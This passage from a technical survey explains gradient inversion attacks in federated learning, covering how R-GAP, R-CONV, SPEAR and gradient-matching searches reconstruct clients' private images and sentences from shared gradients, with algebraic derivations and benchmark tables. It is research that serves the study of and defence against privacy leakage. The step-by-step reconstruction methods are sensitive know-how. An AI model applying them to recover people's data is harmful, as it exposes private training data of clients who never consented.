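Errors can grow even when there are enough equations. The condition number of a matrix measures how much a small relative error in the data can grow in the solution. LeNet, a small convolutional network, had condition numbers of about 32, 6,100 and 18,000 in its three convolutional layers, from last to first, when it used sigmoid activations. With leaky ReLU, they were about 14, 1,300 and 1,200, and R-GAP's error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

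Gradient matching, in contrast, had a much lower error with sigmoid (0.000000037) than with leaky ReLU (0.052). Zhu and Blaschko suggest that poor conditioning helps the search, because a small mismatch in a later layer then corresponds to a large error in the image, so the search has to be precise. Starting the search from R-GAP's result gave an error of 0.0000011 on the sigmoid network with 8% of the usual iterations. On the leaky ReLU network, the same procedure made R-GAP's nearly perfect image worse.

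### Two images with the same gradient

Even when every layer meets the rank condition, one gradient may fit two images. The twin data of two-class networks without biases are an example, and they also occur in convolutional networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU. If the twin is the image multiplied by $c$, every layer's input and $\mu$ are $c$ times as large, so the gradients stay the same only if the error signals change by exactly the opposite factor:

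$$c\,\ell'(c\mu) = \ell'(\mu), \qquad \ell'(\mu) = \frac{-1}{1+e^{\mu}} .$$

When $\mu = 5$ (more than 99% model confidence), the solution other than $c = 1$ is about 0.014, so the twin is almost black. Zhu and Blaschko started gradient matching from a slightly noisy copy of a twin, and the search converged to the twin instead of the real image. Brightening such an image to reveal its content would also amplify any noise left by the search.

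Exact twins of this kind are a special case. A single bias distinguishes them, because its gradient is an error signal not multiplied by any input. With more than two classes, the same factor $c$ would have to work for every class, which it generally can't.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that the solution is very likely unique and that researchers have treated the output of failed searches as alternative solutions. They ran gradient matching on single images, using a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The search stalled at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2 and produced noisy images. Adding noise of up to 16 brightness steps out of 255 to the true images moved the gradients by less than 0.1, so the noisy reconstructions were not solutions.

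This is good evidence about the search, but Fan and colleagues go too far in claiming uniqueness. They state a theorem that the gradient of a fully connected network always determines its input, and credit it to Geiping and colleagues. The original theorem requires a bias, which Fan and colleagues leave out, and without it, twin data are a counterexample. They also expect uniqueness in convolutional networks, partly because the gradient has far more entries than the image has pixels, but the network with three filters and 1.26 million weights shows why having more entries isn't enough.

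### What later methods do without

Chen and Campbell drop R-GAP's assumption that the smallest solution is the right one. At each convolutional layer, they start from R-GAP's solution and adjust it by gradient matching, using the gradients from that layer to the end of the network. They also favour smooth images and penalise violations of the linear equations instead of forbidding them, because the search then converges faster.

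The correction helps mainly when equations are missing. For the network with six 4 × 4 filters, it reduced the error from 0.0346 to 0.0051. For the two networks where R-GAP was already exact, it raised the error from 0.0000 to 0.0008 and 0.0020. Overall it improved six of ten test cases. (The accompanying PSNR values look far better than they should, because they fit a maximum pixel value of 255 while the errors fit a scale from 0 to 1. This adds 48 dB.)

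ReLU is a problem for both methods because they need the layer's outputs $z$ before the activation. A positive ReLU output equals $z$, but a zero shows only that $z$ was not positive, so each zero removes one weight constraint. *R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) does not need $z$. As in a fully connected network, the attacker can compute the error signals from the layer's output, even with ReLU, and then solve for the layer's input using only the gradient constraints.

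This also makes the equations smaller. Each weight of a filter applies to only one channel of the layer's input, such as the red values of an image, so the attacker can solve for each channel separately. But the layer needs many filters. In their 2025 extension, Eltaras and colleagues give the minimum as the number of pixels per channel divided by the number of pixels the filter covers. An 8 × 8 input deep in the network requires only eight 3 × 3 filters. A 32 × 32 image requires 41 filters of 5 × 5, and a 224 × 224 photograph requires 1,024 filters of 7 × 7, whereas the first layer of a standard ResNet has 64.

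*R-CONV* criticises Zhu and Blaschko for reporting that convolutional layers have few useful gradient constraints, but Zhu and Blaschko were describing layers near the image, where this is correct. Deeper layers have smaller inputs and more filters, so their gradient constraints can be more than sufficient. In one test, Eltaras and colleagues reduced the last convolutional layer of CNN6 from 128 filters to 3 and could still recover the image.

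On CIFAR-10, their attack had an average error of about 0.000000003 and took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.0056 and 232 seconds for R-GAP. They ran the two methods on different versions of CNN6, so the times aren't directly comparable. Their reconstructions remained good with ReLU, while R-GAP's did not.

For larger images, the 2025 extension uses gradient constraints in the last two convolutional layers and weight constraints in the first two. Eltaras and colleagues report nearly perfect reconstructions at 64 × 64 pixels and some degradation at 112 × 112. But weight constraints require an invertible activation function, so the extension removes that requirement for small images or very wide layers but not for high-resolution photographs.

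Some common network components still block all of these methods. GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, first fall and then rise as $z$ increases, so the same output can come from two values of $z$ with different derivatives. Max pooling discards all but the largest value in each small region.

Training can also make recovery harder. When Chen and Campbell trained a four-layer network on images of cars and birds before attacking it, R-GAP's error rose from 0.055 to 0.217. In a second network, which had overfitted its training data, the error fell slightly.

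All of these single-image methods also need the gradient of one image by itself. When Zhu and Blaschko gave R-GAP the gradients of two and then five handwritten digits at once, it returned a blend of the digits.

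## Why the gradient of a batch cannot be divided back into its examples

Even a single fully connected layer produces a blend when it processes two different inputs, so convolution is not what causes R-GAP's blend of handwritten digits. The layer's algebra shows what kind of blend comes out and how much is missing from the gradient.

### What the division returns

For one example, the weight gradient of neuron $j$ is its error signal multiplied by the input. For a batch, it is the average of $B$ such products, and the bias gradient is the average of the error signals:

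$$\nabla_{w_j}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\delta_{ij}\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_{b_j}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\delta_{ij} .$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\nabla_{w_j}\mathcal{L}}{\nabla_{b_j}\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\alpha_{ij}\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{\sum_{k}\delta_{kj}} .$$

With $B = 1$ the only weight is 1, and this is the ratio formula. With more examples, the result is an affine combination of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum whose weights, some of which may be negative, add up to one. The weights depend on the error signals, so each neuron generally gives a different combination. Bouros and Liavas state as a lemma that if a neuron's bias gradient isn't zero, its ratio lies in the affine hull of the layer's inputs, which is the set of all their affine combinations. The affine hull of two different images is the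 infinite line through them.

Suppose the batch contains the earlier example $x_1 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)$ and a second input $x_2 = (0.6, 0, 0.9)$. Their error signals at the two neurons are (0.5, −0.25) and (−0.3, 0.45). Dividing by $B = 2$ gives averaged error signals of (0.25, −0.125) and (−0.15, 0.225), and the client sends

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.04 & 0.20 & -0.01 \\ 0.11 & -0.10 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_b\mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 \\ 0.10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

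The ratios are (−0.4, 2.0, −0.1) and (1.1, −1.0, 1.4). If brightness runs from 0 to 1, neither is a valid image. The first is $2.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2$ and the second is $-1.25\,x_1 + 2.25\,x_2$.

How the mixture looks depends on the error signals. If both have the same sign, the ratio is an ordinary weighted average of the two examples and looks like a double exposure. If they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, the weights become large. For example, error signals of 0.5 and −0.49 give $50\,x_1 - 49\,x_2$. If one error signal is much larger than the other, the ratio is close to a clean copy of that example. Error signals of 0.5 and 0.001 give $x_1$ a weight of 0.998 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.002. A batch therefore does little to hide an example whose error signal is much larger than the rest.

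*Cocktail Party Attack* (2022) compares the problem to several people talking at once in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, just as each neuron's gradient is a different mixture of the inputs. Someone who knew the right unmixing matrix could multiply the recordings by it to recover the voices. In the example, six times the first row of the weight gradient plus four times the second is exactly (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). But 6 and 4 come from the error signals, which the server doesn't have.

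### A false pair that fits equally well

Perhaps the server could find the right numbers by trying different pairs of images until one fits. The trouble is that many pairs fit. Replace $x_1$ by (0.4, 0.4, 0.7), keep $x_2$, and change the averaged error signals to (0.50, −0.25) and (−0.40, 0.35). The first row of the weight gradient is then

$$0.50\,(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.7) - 0.40\,(0.6,\,0,\,0.9) = (-0.04,\,0.20,\,-0.01),$$

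as before. The second row and both bias gradients also come out the same. Nothing in this layer's gradient distinguishes the false pair from the true one, and this time both images are valid.

The false image is the midpoint of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but any two different points on the line through the true images would give the same gradient with suitable error signals. Requiring brightness values between 0 and 1 limits the points to the segment from (0.1, 1, 0.4) to (0.6, 0, 0.9), which still contains infinitely many pairs.

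Choosing the pair whose images differ most would not reliably find the true pair. *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020), which found no analytical form for batch reconstruction "in most cases", suggests a similar criterion for its search, a penalty on the squared dot product of every two images. Here the squared dot product is 0.76 for the false pair and 0.32 for the true one, so the penalty favours the true pair. But it is only 0.18 for another false pair, (0.1, 1, 0.4) and $x_2$, which the penalty would favour even more.

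### How many numbers are missing

For larger batches, it helps to write the layer's gradient as a matrix product. Let $X$ be the $B \times n$ matrix with the inputs as rows, and let $\Delta$ be the $m \times B$ matrix of averaged error signals $\delta_{ij}/B$, with one column per example. Then

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = \Delta X, \qquad \nabla_b\mathcal{L} = \Delta\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $B$ ones. The server knows both left sides and wants $X$. But for any invertible $B \times B$ matrix $M$,

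$$\Delta X = (\Delta M^{-1})(MX),$$

so the inputs $MX$ with the error signals $\Delta M^{-1}$ give the same weight gradient. In the false pair above, the rows of $M$ are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

Every factorization of the gradient into matrices of the same sizes as $\Delta$ and $X$ has the form $(\Delta M^{-1})(MX)$ for some invertible $M$, provided that $B$ is at most $n$ and $m$, and that the inputs and the columns of $\Delta$ are each linearly independent. *SPEAR* proves this as a general lemma about matrices. Suppose $\Delta' X' = \Delta X$, where all four matrices have rank $B$. Because $\Delta'$ has rank $B$, some matrix $P$ satisfies $P\Delta' = I$. Multiplying both sides by $P$ gives $X' = MX$, where $M = P\Delta$. Since $X'$ has rank $B$, $M$ must be invertible. Substituting $X' = MX$ into the original equation gives $\Delta' M X = \Delta X$. Since $X$ has rank $B$, it cancels, which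 leaves $\Delta' = \Delta M^{-1}$.

A server can therefore compute some factorisation $LR$ of the weight gradient with a standard routine such as the singular value decomposition. The true factorisation differs from it only by an unknown $B \times B$ matrix $Q$:

$$\Delta = LQ, \qquad X = Q^{-1}R .$$

*SPEAR* calls $Q$ the disaggregation matrix. Finding it is the whole problem, because everything else follows by multiplication.

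The bias gradient narrows the choice. False error signals must satisfy $\Delta M^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \Delta\mathbf{1}$, which, because the columns of $\Delta$ are independent, means $M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$: each row of $M$ must add up to one. So every false input is an affine combination of the true ones. This is $B$ equations for the $B^2$ entries of $M$, and it leaves

$$B^2 - B = B(B-1)$$

free numbers. With one example there are none, and the input is determined. With two there are two, which are the positions of the two false images on the line. A batch of 20 leaves 380, and a batch of 100 leaves 9,900.

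A batch's gradient can leave its examples undetermined even when it gives more equations than there are unknowns. For 20 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and a layer of 200 neurons, the layer's gradient has 200 × 3,073 = 614,600 entries, each giving one equation. The unknowns are 61,440 pixel values and 4,000 error signals, so there are more than nine equations for each unknown. Yet 380 numbers remain free, because most of the equations are redundant. Every row of the weight gradient is a combination of the same 20 images. A wider layer only adds more combinations of them, so once the rank conditions hold, adding neurons leaves the same 380 numbers free.

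(Some of the matrices $M$ merely reorder the examples, which costs an attacker nothing.)

### What the layer still reveals

Division can't reconstruct unknown images from a batch, but the layer's gradient does determine the batch's affine hull, which supports a very good membership test. An attacker who has a candidate photograph can easily check whether it lies in the hull. The hull of 20 images has only 19 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so an unrelated photograph practically never lies in it. A match is therefore strong evidence that the photograph was in the batch. In the example, the line through the two ratios contains (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) but not (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

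Both this test and reading $B$ from the rank depend on the rank conditions. Identical images count as one example toward the rank, and an example that activates no neuron in a ReLU layer doesn't count. If a layer has fewer neurons than the batch has examples, its gradient can't have rank $B$, and even the hull is only partly known.

The gradient of a classifier's output layer is particularly hard to divide back into examples. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under softmax and cross-entropy, each example's error signals in that layer add up to zero. With ordinary labels, this is because the predicted probabilities and the label both add up to one. The rank of the layer's gradient is therefore at most one less than the number of classes. With ten classes, a server looking only at the output layer couldn't tell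 a batch of 9 from a batch of 90.

### Why working backwards doesn't help

R-GAP does not avoid this problem, even though it computes the error signals instead of dividing them out. The server could solve $\Delta X = \nabla_W\mathcal{L}$ for all the inputs at once if it knew $\Delta$ and the columns of $\Delta$ were independent. But R-GAP gets a layer's error signals from the reconstruction of the layer after it, and for a batch it would need those signals separately for each example.

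The trouble starts at the last layer, where Zhu and Blaschko get $\mu$, the score multiplied by the label, from the product of the weights and the gradient. For a batch, that product is an average:

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\cdot w = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{-\mu_i}{1+e^{\mu_i}} .$$

This is one equation for $B$ unknowns. If the two examples have $\mu_1 = -1$ and $\mu_2 = 2$, the terms are 0.731 and −0.238, and their average is 0.246. R-GAP would solve for a single value and get about −0.41, as if the batch were one slightly misclassified example. Every later step would then use this value, which belongs to neither example.

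Even if the server knew the correct average error signals in the last layer, it couldn't pass them back through a ReLU layer, because each example activates its own set of neurons. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to a neuron's output is 0.4 for one example and −0.4 for another, and only the first example activates the neuron. The error signals are then 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2. But the derivatives average 0, and the server can't get 0.2 from that average without knowing which example activated the neuron. So the server needs the error signals to separate the examples, but can't compute those signals without already having the individual examples.

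Zhu and Blaschko left the analytic reconstruction of batches as an open question.

### Whether the other layers settle the matter

The argument so far proves only that one layer's linear equations don't determine the batch. The whole gradient may still determine it, because a false batch must also produce the right gradient in every other layer, and its error signals must be the ones the network computes for its images.

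The false pair shows how strong this requirement can be. It contains $x_2$, which is also in the true pair, but requires averaged error signals of (−0.40, 0.35) for it instead of (−0.15, 0.225). The server knows the network, so it can compute the error signals that $x_2$ produces with each possible label. The true label gives (−0.15, 0.225), so the false pair is possible only if a different label happens to give exactly (−0.40, 0.35). With ten classes, there are nine other labels that could do so.

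More generally, the network has to reproduce all $mB$ error signals of a false batch. For 20 images and 200 neurons, that is 4,000 conditions on 380 free numbers, and the gradients of later layers add more conditions. This count suggests, but doesn't prove, that a wide layer in a classifier rarely allows a false batch.

For some networks, however, the whole gradient fits infinitely many batches. Suppose a network predicts quantities such as house prices, its loss is the squared error, and every example activates every neuron. The network is linear as long as every neuron stays active, so if $M$ mixes the inputs, it mixes the values in every later layer in the same way. Mixing the error signals with $M^{-1}$ then cancels $M$ in every layer's gradient. The server can produce these error signals by choosing suitable false targets, provided any real number is a possible target.

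A classifier's gradient also fits more than one batch if its first layer is narrow enough. Suliman and colleagues ask whether a model's owner could pretend to have trained it on different data. They look for changes to a batch's images that leave the first layer's outputs unchanged and cancel out in its weight gradient. The labels stay the same, so all later values and error signals do too.

This works even for three images and two neurons. Let the first layer's weights be

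$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let the batch consist of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, with averaged error signals of (0.25, −0.125), (−0.15, 0.225) and (0.10, 0.10). Neither neuron responds to the pattern (0.10, −0.05, −0.05), because $W$ multiplied by it is zero. Subtract the pattern from the first two images and add it to the third. In the weight gradient, the changes cancel, because the first two columns of error signals add up to the third. The new images are (0.1, 0.85, 0.55), (0.5, 0.05, 0.95) and (0.6, 0.45, 0.45). All three are valid, and no entry of the gradient has changed in any layer.

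Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many such changes exist if $nB > m(n + B)$. They demonstrate this with 32 handwritten digits and a network with 8 hidden neurons, where the false batch's gradient differs from the true one by about $10^{-7}$. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because $B > m$ and $n > m$ together are enough. If $B > m$, some combination of the columns of $\Delta$ is zero, and if $n > m$, some pattern of pixels has no effect on any neuron. For images of 784 pixels and a layer of 200 neurons, their inequality requires a batch of at least 269 images, when 201 is sufficient.

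Such batches solve the equations with real numbers, but stored images have whole-number brightness levels. Suliman and colleagues searched exhaustively for a second valid batch, using images of four pixels, two to six brightness levels and three classes. The largest completed search covered about 7.6 million batches. None of the searches found a second valid batch, even for logistic regression on batches of three to five images, where they had proved that infinitely many real-valued alternatives exist. Each search started from only one sampled batch, so this is weak evidence about photographs. Still, it fits their conjecture that finding a valid substitute, which a forger needs, may be computationally infeasible. The rarity of substitutes helps a reconstruction attack, because the true batch may be the only valid one.

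*Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the much broader claim that infinitely many batches give exactly the same gradient whenever a batch has no isolated example, meaning one that alone activates some neuron in the first ReLU layer. The construction above supports this claim for batches with more examples than that layer has neurons, which is also where the paper proposes a defence. For wide layers the claim looks too strong. In the two-image example, both images activate both neurons, so neither is isolated, but in a classifier with one-hot labels the two free numbers still have to satisfy four conditions on the error signals. *SPEAR* also doesn't need isolated examples.

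Other parts of the gradient can also separate the batch directly. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) does this for a network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. It ignores the first layer's gradient and uses the gradient of the output weights, which has one entry per hidden neuron. The attack multiplies each entry by a cubic polynomial of that neuron's incoming weights and adds up the results. With enough neurons, the sum approximates

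$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lambda_i\; x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a number for each example and $x \otimes x \otimes x$ is the three-dimensional table of all products of three entries of $x$.

Sums of such three-way tables avoid the ambiguity of matrices. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum of two-way tables $x \otimes x$ as the rotated pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), but the first entry in the sum of three-way tables is 1 for the original pair and about 0.71 for the rotated one. If the inputs are linearly independent and no $\lambda_i$ is zero, the exact sum can be split into $B$ such terms in only one way, apart from their order. The server can therefore recover the inputs approximately, even though the first layer's gradient alone would leave $B(B-1)$ numbers free.

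### Information and computation

Even if only one batch fits the gradient, finding it can take too long. A faster algorithm can remove this protection, but no amount of computing power can distinguish two batches with identical gradients.

*SPEAR* finds that when $B$ is much smaller than the layer's dimensions, the gradient contains the inputs without loss, with high probability. But to recover them, its method uses the zeros in $\Delta$ to find the disaggregation matrix by trying random sets of neurons, and the expected number of tries roughly doubles with each additional example. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 tries, which a graphics processor handles quickly. For a batch of 50, the same formula gives about $2.7 \times 10^{15}$.

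The gradient still contains the inputs at $B = 50$. When *SPEAR* used an approximate reconstruction from gradient matching to choose more promising sets of neurons, it recovered all ten of its test batches of that size. *SPEAR* also points out that a server can store gradients and network states practically indefinitely. If a client's data is protected only by the amount of computation today's attacks require, a more efficient attack could recover it later.

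## Searching for data whose gradient matches

A server that can't separate a batch's gradient into individual examples can still test a guess about the batch. It has the model, so it can compute the gradient of any proposed batch and compare it with the gradient the client sent. Gradient matching repeats this test, adjusting dummy data until the two gradients agree.

### The original algorithm

Zhu and colleagues made this a complete attack in 2019 and called it Deep Leakage from Gradients. (According to Zhu and Blaschko, an earlier attack had already used gradient matching as one component of a larger system.) Write $g$ for the observed gradient, $\theta$ for the model's parameters, and $\hat X$ and $\hat Y$ for the dummy inputs and labels. The search minimises the squared distance

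$$D(\hat X, \hat Y) = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\hat X, \hat Y) - g \rVert^2 .$$

It works as follows:

1. Fill the dummy inputs and labels with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the dummy data.
3. Compute $D$, the squared difference between the two gradients, summed over all parameters.
4. Differentiate $D$ with respect to the dummy data, and change the data so that $D$ falls.
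5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

The smallest possible case has one input, one neuron with weight 1 and bias 0, and the loss $\frac12(z-1)^2$. The error signal is $x - 1$, so the weight and bias gradients are $x(x-1)$ and $x-1$. If the true input is 3, the server observes (6, 2). A guess of 2 gives (2, 1), so $D = 4^2 + 1^2 = 17$. Raising the guess slightly would raise the two gradients at rates of 3 and 1, which means that $D$ would fall at a rate of 2(4 × 3 + 1 × 1) = 26. With a step size of 0.01, the guess moves to 2.26 and $D$ drops to about 10.5. Further small steps lead to 3. (The ratio formula gets there immediately, since 6/2 = 3.)

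The rates 3 and 1 are second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to a parameter and once with respect to the input, so the method needs a twice-differentiable network. ReLU networks don't meet this requirement, although Zhu and colleagues call it a mild assumption that most modern networks meet. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when a neuron becomes active, so the neuron's weight gradient and $D$ can jump too. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function and removed strides, which make a filter skip positions.

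For step 4 they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of $D$ from its recent steps. They ran it for 1,200 iterations on images. To search for the labels as well as the images, they gave each dummy example one adjustable number per class and converted these numbers to probabilities with softmax. Later attacks usually determine the labels first, for example with Zhao and colleagues' sign rule.

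The method also worked on text. Words are discrete, so the search adjusted the lists of numbers that represent words inside BERT, a language model, and then replaced each list with the nearest real word. In three examples from a conference website, the search had recovered the sentences almost completely after 30 iterations.

### Why a search can separate a batch

Division fails on a batch because one layer's equations allow the error signals to take any values. In a search, however, the server computes them from the dummy data. The false pair in the earlier two-image example would match the gradient only with error signals that the network doesn't produce for that pair when the labels are correct. Its gradient therefore doesn't match, and $D$ stays above zero.

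The search also uses the equations of all layers at once, including convolutional ones, and needs neither biases nor an invertible activation function. Unlike R-GAP, it starts with a guess at the whole batch, however wrong, so it doesn't have to work out each example's error signals before it has the examples.

The order of the examples in a batch doesn't affect the gradient, so a batch of eight different examples has 8! = 40,320 equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that updating the whole batch at once converged too slowly, and they suspected that the many orderings made it hard for the optimiser to settle on a direction. They instead updated one dummy example per step, in rotation, which made convergence fast and stable. Larger batches still needed more iterations, and the attack worked only on batches of up to eight images, each at most 64 × 64 pixels.

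### Local minima and other failures

A search can stop at the wrong answer even when only one input fits the gradient exactly. In the one-neuron example, $D = (x-3)^2\left((x+2)^2+1\right)$. Small downhill steps lead to the true input, $x = 3$, from any starting point above about 0.28. From any starting point below that, they lead to a local minimum at about −1.78, where $D$ is about 24 and any small change in $x$ increases it.

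Real searches, which have thousands of variables, depend on the starting point in the same way. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) compares five kinds of starting image and reports that the choice affects both the quality of the result and the number of iterations. An attacker can try several starting points and keep the result with the smallest $D$, though this takes more computation.

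Some theorems guarantee convergence, but they rest on an assumption that this problem violates. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reconstruction error if the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. Such a function has only one minimum. The one-neuron example has two, and so does any batch of two different images with the same label, because swapping the images gives a second solution.

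Guo and colleagues also conclude from their bound that the attack gets worse as batches and images grow, because the bound increases with the square root of the total number of pixels. But the bound is on the length of the whole error vector, which grows at that rate even if the typical error per pixel stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the decline in quality that their experiments show.

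If $D$ remains well above zero, the server knows that the search has failed, but not why. Rounding is one possible cause. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes an attack on an object detector in which the objective varied by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. The attack produced a uniform image in single precision and revealed faint but visible structure in double precision. Even $D = 0$ doesn't prove that the search has succeeded, because two different inputs can have the same gradient, as twin data do.

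### Three changes for realistic networks

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues kept the basic method but changed the distance, the optimiser and the assumptions about the image. They treated the label $y$ as known and minimised

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\hat x, y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\hat x, y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x)$$

over images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

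The first two terms are the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two gradients but not on their lengths. It equals half the squared distance between the gradients after both are scaled to length 1. They reasoned that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction contains much more information about the image. If training makes all gradients a thousand times shorter, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of a million, while the cosine distance stays the same.

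The last term is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, while 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has 1.8. Photographs mostly consist of smooth areas separated by edges, so the term penalises them less than noise. Its weight $\alpha$ is usually 0.01.

Geiping and colleagues also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, which doesn't estimate curvature. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of an objective that already contains first derivatives of the loss, so it effectively needs third derivatives, which cause problems in ReLU networks. They gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's derivative, a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give wrong answers. A pixel with a tiny derivative then counts as much as one with a large derivative. Adam averages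 these signs over many steps, so it can still make fine adjustments.

They compared the two methods on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, attacking one image at a time. The LeNet in this test is the shallow sigmoid network of Zhu and colleagues, and ResNet20-4 is a deeper network with ReLU.

| Network | State | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | untrained | 46.25 dB | 18.00 dB |
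| LeNet | trained | 13.24 dB | 18.08 dB |
| ResNet20-4 | untrained | 10.29 dB | 19.83 dB |
| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 dB | 13.95 dB |

The older method performs much better on the untrained LeNet, the setting it was designed for. A typical pixel is off by about 0.5% of the full range at 46 dB and about 13% at 18 dB. Total variation may explain part of this gap. The cosine distance is zero at the true image, and smoothing the image slightly barely changes it. The same smoothing reduces the total variation, which lowers the combined objective, so the search settles on an image that is a little too smooth.

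Once the LeNet is trained, the older method loses 33 dB, which contradicts the claim by Zhu and colleagues that the attack can happen at any time during training. The newer method hardly changes on the LeNet and does much better than the older one on the ResNet. It used only one starting point per image, while the older method used 16 on the LeNet and 8 on the ResNet.

An ablation undid one change at a time to show which ones mattered. On a trained ResNet-18, the full method averaged 20.12 dB over ten images. It averaged 15.13 dB with squared distance instead of cosine distance, and only 5.13 dB with L-BFGS instead of Adam, which is worse than a plain mid-grey image, which always scores at least 6 dB. Removing total variation reduced the average to 19.96 dB, a difference far too small to measure with ten images. The signs also helped only slightly.

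### Larger photographs

With these changes, Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs, one at a time, from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152. They attacked every thousandth image of the validation set rather than choosing easy cases. The results varied greatly. Two photographs of tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan contained almost no usable information.

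The errors reflected what the network had learned. The reconstructions drifted towards typical features of the class, such as bluer feathers on a grouse or larger eyes on an owl. Objects often appeared in the wrong place, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. Developers commonly shift and crop training images so that the network learns to recognise an object anywhere, so its gradients contain less information about the object's position.

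Some of that information comes from the edges of the image. Convolutional layers usually surround the image with zeros, which makes the borders different from the middle. When Geiping and colleagues used a network that wraps each edge around to the opposite one instead, the search could no longer locate the object.

Making a network wider didn't protect the images. With 128 channels instead of 16, results varied more from run to run, but the best reconstruction from several runs improved from 19 dB to almost 23 dB. Greater depth made little difference in these tests.

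### Eight images, then a hundred

For batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 16.49 dB, so the typical pixel was off by about 15% of the full range. The network was untrained, and Geiping and colleagues gave the attack the correct labels and never put two images with the same label in a batch. Distinct, known labels remove the ordering problem because each dummy image can correspond to only one original image.

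Repeated labels make the attack much less effective. Guo and colleagues ran it on batches of four CIFAR-10 images. With four different labels, the score was 22.03 dB. When two, three and four images had the same label, it fell to 19.95, 18.36 and 14.03 dB. They attribute the drop to the gradients being similar. When all four labels were the same, the gradient of a single image had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the gradient of the whole batch. Images that share a label are also interchangeable again, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

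Geiping and colleagues then tried to reconstruct 100 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using only their averaged gradient. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the object was easy to identify in the best ones. They displayed the five most recognisable and put the full set in an appendix. They had expected all the images to be degraded about equally and called the unevenness the most surprising result.

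One reason is that examples contribute unequally to the average. Suppose two examples have perpendicular gradients with lengths of 10 and 0.1. A dummy batch that reproduces the first gradient and contributes nothing for the second has a cosine distance of only about 0.00005. Recovering the second image would barely reduce that distance, so the image can stay as noise. Chance matters too. Geiping and colleagues describe success for individual images as "semi-random, depending on the initialization". *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula linking recovered images to gradients, and also finds that protection is unfair, with some examples more exposed than others.

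An average score hides such differences. If 95 reconstructions score 10 dB and five score 30 dB, the mean is 11 dB, although five people's pictures are exposed. The number of recognisable images is more informative, but a single run may underestimate how many an attacker can recover. If each image had an independent 5% chance of being recognisable in each run, 20 runs would expose about 64% of the batch at least once. Real runs aren't independent, because some images are consistently harder to recover, but the attacker can repeat the search as often as computing time allows.

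### How the method performs now

These results date from 2020, and researchers still use the method as a baseline. Its performance depends heavily on the network, and on fully connected networks it can partly recover large batches. In 2024, *SPEAR* compared an updated version, with known labels, against its own exact method. On batches of 20 ImageNet images, gradient matching reached 19.6 dB and the exact method reached 124.2 dB and was nine times faster. In a smaller test with ten batches per setting, gradient matching reached 26.5 dB for 50 images and a layer of 400 neurons, and 32.8 dB for 100 images and a layer of 2,000. The larger batch probably scored better because the layer was much wider.

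Bouros and Liavas tested the method in 2026 on trained networks with three fully connected layers, without giving it the labels. They measured LPIPS, which compares images using the features of a trained neural network and is lower when the images are more similar. As a rough guide, the four-image batches of Guo and colleagues had an LPIPS of 0.056 at 22 dB and 0.182 at 14 dB.

| Batch size $B$ | CIFAR-10, ReLU | Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU |
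|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.469 | 0.115 |
| 32 | 0.350 | 0.634 | 0.192 |
| 64 | 0.482 | 0.703 | 0.329 |
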